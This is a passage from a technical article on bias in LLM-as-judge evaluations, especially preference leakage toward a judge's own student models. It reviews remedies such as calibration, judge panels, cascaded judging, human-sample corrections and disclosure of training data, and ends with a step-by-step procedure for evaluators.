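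For the same reason, a lower Error Bias doesn't necessarily mean better judging. In the invented example, calibration might cut the 30 mistakes to 24 and raise the 12 to 17. Error Bias would fall from 18 points to 7, but total mistakes would only fall from 42 to 41.

The evaluator needs the judge's probabilities and has to know which answer came from the target. In practice, the evaluator also needs human verdicts on the held-back cases, because without them a deserved preference looks the same as an undeserved one. Li and colleagues don't say how many cases they used.

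*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (October 2026) develops the same idea with more theory. For each suspected bias, it defines a group of comparisons, such as those in which only the first answer comes from the judge's model family. It then adjusts the judge's confidence to match human preferences within every group. In this example, if the judge gives the first answer an 80% chance of being better, people should prefer that answer about 80% of the time.

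The proofs show that when the evaluator names a group, the remaining bias depends only on how closely the method has matched confidence to preference and on how common the group is. For an unnamed group, the method reduces bias only to the extent that the judge's errors on that group show up in the numerical summary of the text that the method receives. On five benchmarks, the method reduced miscalibration and improved the judge's predictions of human preferences. The groups include model families but not training history, so testing the method on preference leakage would require adding a group for the judge's own student models.

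### Why paraphrasing failed here

Rewriting students' answers without their usual style nearly halved the PLS for GPT-4o and Gemini, but paraphrasing did not reduce Error Bias. The two tests used different judges and rewrote the answers differently. In the first, Qwen-3-8B removed one named feature at a time. In the second, paraphrasing was meant to reduce the overlap in wording and style between judge and answers. This is closest to the "wording changed" version of the first test, which was the least effective of the three versions.

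Paraphrasing the answers also affects the measures differently. The PLS can fall just because the two students' answers become more alike. Error Bias compares one judge's choices with people's, so similarity between the answers doesn't by itself lower it. It may even rise, because people judged the original answers while the judge saw the paraphrases. If a paraphrase improves a clumsily worded answer that people rejected, the judge can reasonably prefer it and still be counted as wrong.

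The simplest test would be to have Qwen rewrite the human-labelled pairs, have new people compare the rewritten versions, and compute both measures. Paraphrasing is useful for studying leakage, but without such a test there is no evidence that it works as a remedy.

### One model for training, another for evaluation

An evaluator can also avoid related judges from the start. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* argued for this in February 2026, using the task of choosing children's stories that suit a given culture. Google's Gemma 2 wrote about 33,000 stories. Llama 3.1 8B scored them from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained ranking models on those scores. Yi-1.5 9B also scored the stories, but the researchers used its scores only for the final evaluation, not for training, choosing settings or deciding when to stop training.

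The researchers measured how well each method put the best stories in its top five, with 1 as a perfect score. Random order scored 0.571. Sorting by Llama's scores got 0.689, so Llama's preferences partly matched Yi's. A large ranking model trained on Llama's scores got only 0.577, which the researchers attribute to quirks in Llama's scoring that Yi doesn't share. If they are right, using separate models for training and judging exposed annotation overfitting.

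But the model may just have learned badly. One could tell the difference by grading the same rankings with Llama's scores and checking whether the model does much better. The study doesn't report this comparison, although it would have taken almost no extra work because Llama had already scored the stories. The study therefore shows that separation is workable, but not how much leakage it removes.

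The researchers admit that "leakage-free" doesn't cover pre-training data, which Yi and Llama probably share. They argue that this shared background can't produce agreement by itself, because the two judges' scores correlated at 0.65 on one outside dataset, Moral Stories, but at only 0.05 on another. They also take the 0.65 as a sign of alignment with human norms, although it only measures agreement between the two models, and no person scored the stories.

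The comparison of GPT-4o's and Gemini's student models better supports using an unrelated judge, because Llama's judgments were much closer to the human annotators' than Gemini's were.

### Panels of judges

A panel with one judge from each model family, like that of Awuni and colleagues, reduces the effect of any one judge's bias. If one judge in four overrates its student by 12.8 points and the others are accurate, the panel's average is 3.2 points too high. Leaving that judge out would remove the error, but only if the evaluator knows that the judge and student are related.

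Averaging can't remove mistakes that the judges share. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. For nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, 5.1% of the total, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. A few of the 51 may have faulty labels, but shared errors are the more likely explanation for most of them.

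High agreement within a panel can therefore be misleading. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, tested this on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people and five models, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored each answer. The table gives the average correlation between pairs of raters.

| Quality scored | Two models | A model and a person | Two people |
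|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting the task's checkable requirements | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 |

On the last two qualities, the models agreed with each other about as much as people agreed with each other, but they agreed much less with people. An evaluator who saw only the first column would think the panel was as reliable as a group of human raters.

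Mukherjee and colleagues then averaged the scores of several models and compared the result with the average of two people. They held out the third person as a yardstick and projected what a panel of unlimited size would reach. They report angles, whose cosines are correlations:

| Quality scored | One model | Five models | Unlimited models | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable requirements | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
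| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

They conclude that no panel of these models, however large, would reach the human level on the two subjective qualities. But they extrapolate from panels of one to five models, and the shortfall on hallucinations is so small that it could easily disappear with other data. Five models together do much better than a single model and come close to one additional human rater. The sounder conclusion is that adding more models stops helping near that point.

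Using judges from different companies doesn't guarantee that they will judge differently either. In a second dataset, on health advice, each of the three most similar pairs of judges combined models from different companies. The only pair from the same family, two Qwen models, ranked fourth.

### Sending doubtful cases to a stronger judge

The remedies above apply either to prompted judges or to any judge. Huang and colleagues propose CascadedEval for fine-tuned judges that do badly outside their own benchmark. The fine-tuned judge grades everything, and GPT-4 regrades the half of the cases where that judge was least confident.

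Huang and colleagues measure a judge's confidence from the probabilities it gives each possible next word as it writes its verdict. If nearly all the probability is on one word, the entropy (a measure of spread) is low and the judge is confident. To isolate the confidence that came from fine-tuning, they subtract the entropy of the model before fine-tuning on the same verdict.

The table gives accuracy in percent for JudgeLM. The third column shows the expected accuracy when GPT-4 judges a random half of the cases.

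| Test | JudgeLM alone | Random half to GPT-4 | CascadedEval | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALAD-Bench | 82.8 | 90.8 | 96.4 | 98.8 |
| JudgeLM's | 82.4 | 83.3 | 84.5 | 84.2 |
| PandaLM's | 68.2 | 72.0 | 75.1 | 75.8 |
| Auto-J's | 45.3 | 51.1 | 54.1 | 56.9 |
| Average | 69.7 | 74.3 | 77.5 | 78.9 |

CascadedEval gains 7.8 points on average, of which 4.6 would come from using GPT-4 on a random half of the cases. Choosing the half that the fine-tuned judge is least confident about adds the other 3.2 and helps on all four tests. The method halves the cost of GPT-4, though the evaluator must still run the fine-tuned judge and its starting model. The starting model may be unnecessary, because on the half that JudgeLM was most confident about, its accuracy averaged 79.1% with the subtraction and 79.6% without it.

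A judge that has learned one team's annotation habits can be confident and wrong, and CascadedEval never sends those cases to the stronger judge. JudgeLM matched the labels only 56.3% of the time even on the half of Auto-J's test where it was most confident. The method also does nothing against preference leakage. JudgeLM was trained on GPT-4's verdicts, so when its low-confidence cases go to GPT-4, both judges are related to any model trained on GPT-4's outputs. An evaluator could use a stronger judge from another model family, but Huang and colleagues tested only GPT-4 in that role.

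### Retraining

Retraining can fix problems that CascadedEval leaves in place, but it takes more work. Training on answers from newer models improved judges' accuracy on those answers, and Liu and colleagues' assistant-guided method weakened a judge's preference for its teacher model. Each required new data and another training run. Evaluators can't freely retrain a closed model, and those who do retrain a judge may have to do so again when the next generation of models arrives.

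The data also have to target a bias that somebody has already identified. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) produce worse answers with a misleading feature, such as a confident tone or invented citations, and train judges to reject them. They report that this reduced bias and largely preserved the judges' general ability. Their 12 types of bias include length, flattery and position, but not self-preference, family preference or a shared training history. Extending the method to leakage would take care, because a judge that saw its students' answers only as the worse ones would learn to mark down all its students' answers.

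Fine-tuning a judge on human labels may not make it agree much more with people either. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on human ratings of health advice. The models began to use about as much of the rating scale as people did, but their average correlation with human scores rose only from 0.081 to 0.129. The best result in the experiment was still a weak correlation of 0.184, which one of the fine-tuned models reached when it was also shown human-rated examples while judging.

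### Correcting the total with a human sample

An evaluator who only needs a model's overall score doesn't have to repair individual verdicts. It is enough to estimate how far off the judge is on average. People label a random sample of the answers, the judge labels all of them, and

corrected score = human score on the sample + λ × (judge's score on all answers − judge's score on the sample)

Suppose people accept 58% of 200 sampled letters, and the judge accepts 66% of the same letters and 68% of all 5,000. The corrected score is 58 + λ(68 − 66), which is 60% when λ = 1. The PPI++ method sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. The same calculation works for win rates.

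If the judge favours this model, the sample reflects that bias and the correction removes it. The evaluator doesn't need to know why the judge is biased or who trained the model.

This protection disappears if the evaluator saves money by measuring the judge's errors on one model and applying them to another. The usual formula for doing so is

true share = (p + s₀ − 1) / (s₁ + s₀ − 1)

where p is the share of answers the judge accepts, s₁ the share of good answers it accepts, and s₀ the share of bad answers it rejects. Take two models that both write 60% good letters. The judge accepts 90% of good letters from either. It rejects 70% of the bad ones from an unrelated model but only 60% of those from its own student, so it accepts 66% of the first model's letters and 70% of the second's. Correcting both with the unrelated model's error rates gives 60% and 66.7%. The student's false lead has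 grown from 4 points to 6.7.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) combines a correction of this type with confidence intervals, and finds that the correction can remain valid when the test data changes, given an assumption about the judge. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, states this assumption explicitly: the judge's errors may depend on whether an answer is correct but not on which model wrote it, a condition that preference leakage violates.

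The condition can also fail without leakage. Fiedler had two judges, Gemma 4 and Mistral Large, mark answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. He computed s₁ + s₀ − 1 for each judge, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, Gemma 4 scored 0.181 with Gemma 3's answers and 0.528 with Qwen's. Mistral Large showed a similar gap (0.094 and 0.382), so the family tie between the two Gemma models is probably not the cause. In the harder of his two subjects, a comparison that used the same error rates for both models ranked the wrong one higher with high confidence. In his simulations, PPI++ with separate labels for each model stayed reliable.

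Human labels are expensive, so *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines a small human-labelled set with a large judge-labelled one to estimate a model's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together. It keeps the judge's error rates within bounds derived from the human labels, which stops the estimate from drifting to implausible values when those labels are few. For example, if the judge caught 32 of 40 failures that people found, its estimated detection rate must stay between roughly 71% and 86%.

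On a safety dataset with answers from Alpaca-7B, this lowered the mean squared error by about 9% compared with existing methods, roughly what 10% more human labels would achieve. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence and setting bounds for each group lowered it by more than 30% when labels were scarce. The bounds introduce a small bias, which matters more as the sample grows, and the method works only with yes-or-no labels. Shen and colleagues take both sets from the same model, so their approach should still work when the judge favours that model, though they didn't test it on a model trained on the judge's outputs.

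A smaller bias takes more labels to detect. When a judge and people agree on 80% of pairs, about 300 labelled pairs are enough to estimate the judge's average bias to within five points. Getting to within 2.5 points takes about 1,200. Many of the leakage effects measured so far are 5 to 13 points, so a few hundred labels can detect the larger ones.

### What disclosure of training history would allow

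Several of these remedies require the evaluator to know which models are related. Li and colleagues limited their study of real leaderboards to AlpacaEval and Arena partly because developers have documented few teacher-student pairs, and most leaderboards don't record such details.

A useful record would list every model that supplied training data, whether it supplied answers or only labels, and roughly what share of the data it supplied. These details matter because leakage was much weaker when a model supplied only labels, and rose with the share of data the model generated. For a fine-tuned judge, the record would also list the source of the labels in its training data.

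With such records, a leaderboard could grade each model using only judges with no known tie to it. It could also add "student of the judge" as a group in a method like the one in *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge*, whose proven guarantees are strongest for groups that the evaluator names. Researchers could also compare how much the results for students and unrelated models change when the judge changes, which the Vicuna analysis did not do.

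Disclosure wouldn't reveal everything, because a developer may not know how much chatbot text was in its web data. Li and colleagues suggest software that uses models' answers to estimate how closely they are related, but further training can erase the evidence. No one has yet shown that publishing training histories makes rankings fairer, so the case for publishing them is that the other remedies need the information.

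### A procedure for evaluators

The steps below put the cheap precautions first. Warnings in the prompt and paraphrasing are not among them, since neither helped when tested.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. List the known generators of each model, the judge's family and, for a fine-tuned judge, its labellers. | No direct test, but steps 2 and 3 depend on it. |
| 2. Pick a judge with no known tie to any of the models. If there is none, exclude each judge from grading its own students. | Fair. Related judges favoured their students in most controlled contests, but no study has measured how much bias separation removes. |
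| 3. Judge every pair in both orders, and repeat the evaluation with a second unrelated judge. | Good for detecting position bias and unstable rankings. Agreement between the judges doesn't prove them right. |
| 4. Before using a fine-tuned judge, compare it with its starting model on human labels from the intended task. | Good as a check, since it measures the gain or loss directly. |
| 5. If that judge is weak on some cases, send the least confident ones to a stronger, unrelated judge. | Fair for accuracy, from one study with older models. Untested with an unrelated second judge. |
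| 6. Have people compare about 300 random pairs for each contest that matters, without seeing which model wrote what, and correct each contest with its own labels. | Good in theory, simulations and tests on ordinary judge errors. Untested on a judge's own students. |
| 7. Report the corrected result with its margin of error, and call the contest undecided if the margin includes a tie. | Good. Fiedler found near-ties fragile even when the judge's error rates looked similar for both models. |
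| 8. Collect new labels when the judge or the model changes. | Good for a change of model, where reused error rates reversed a comparison. For a change of judge, it follows from how the correction works. |
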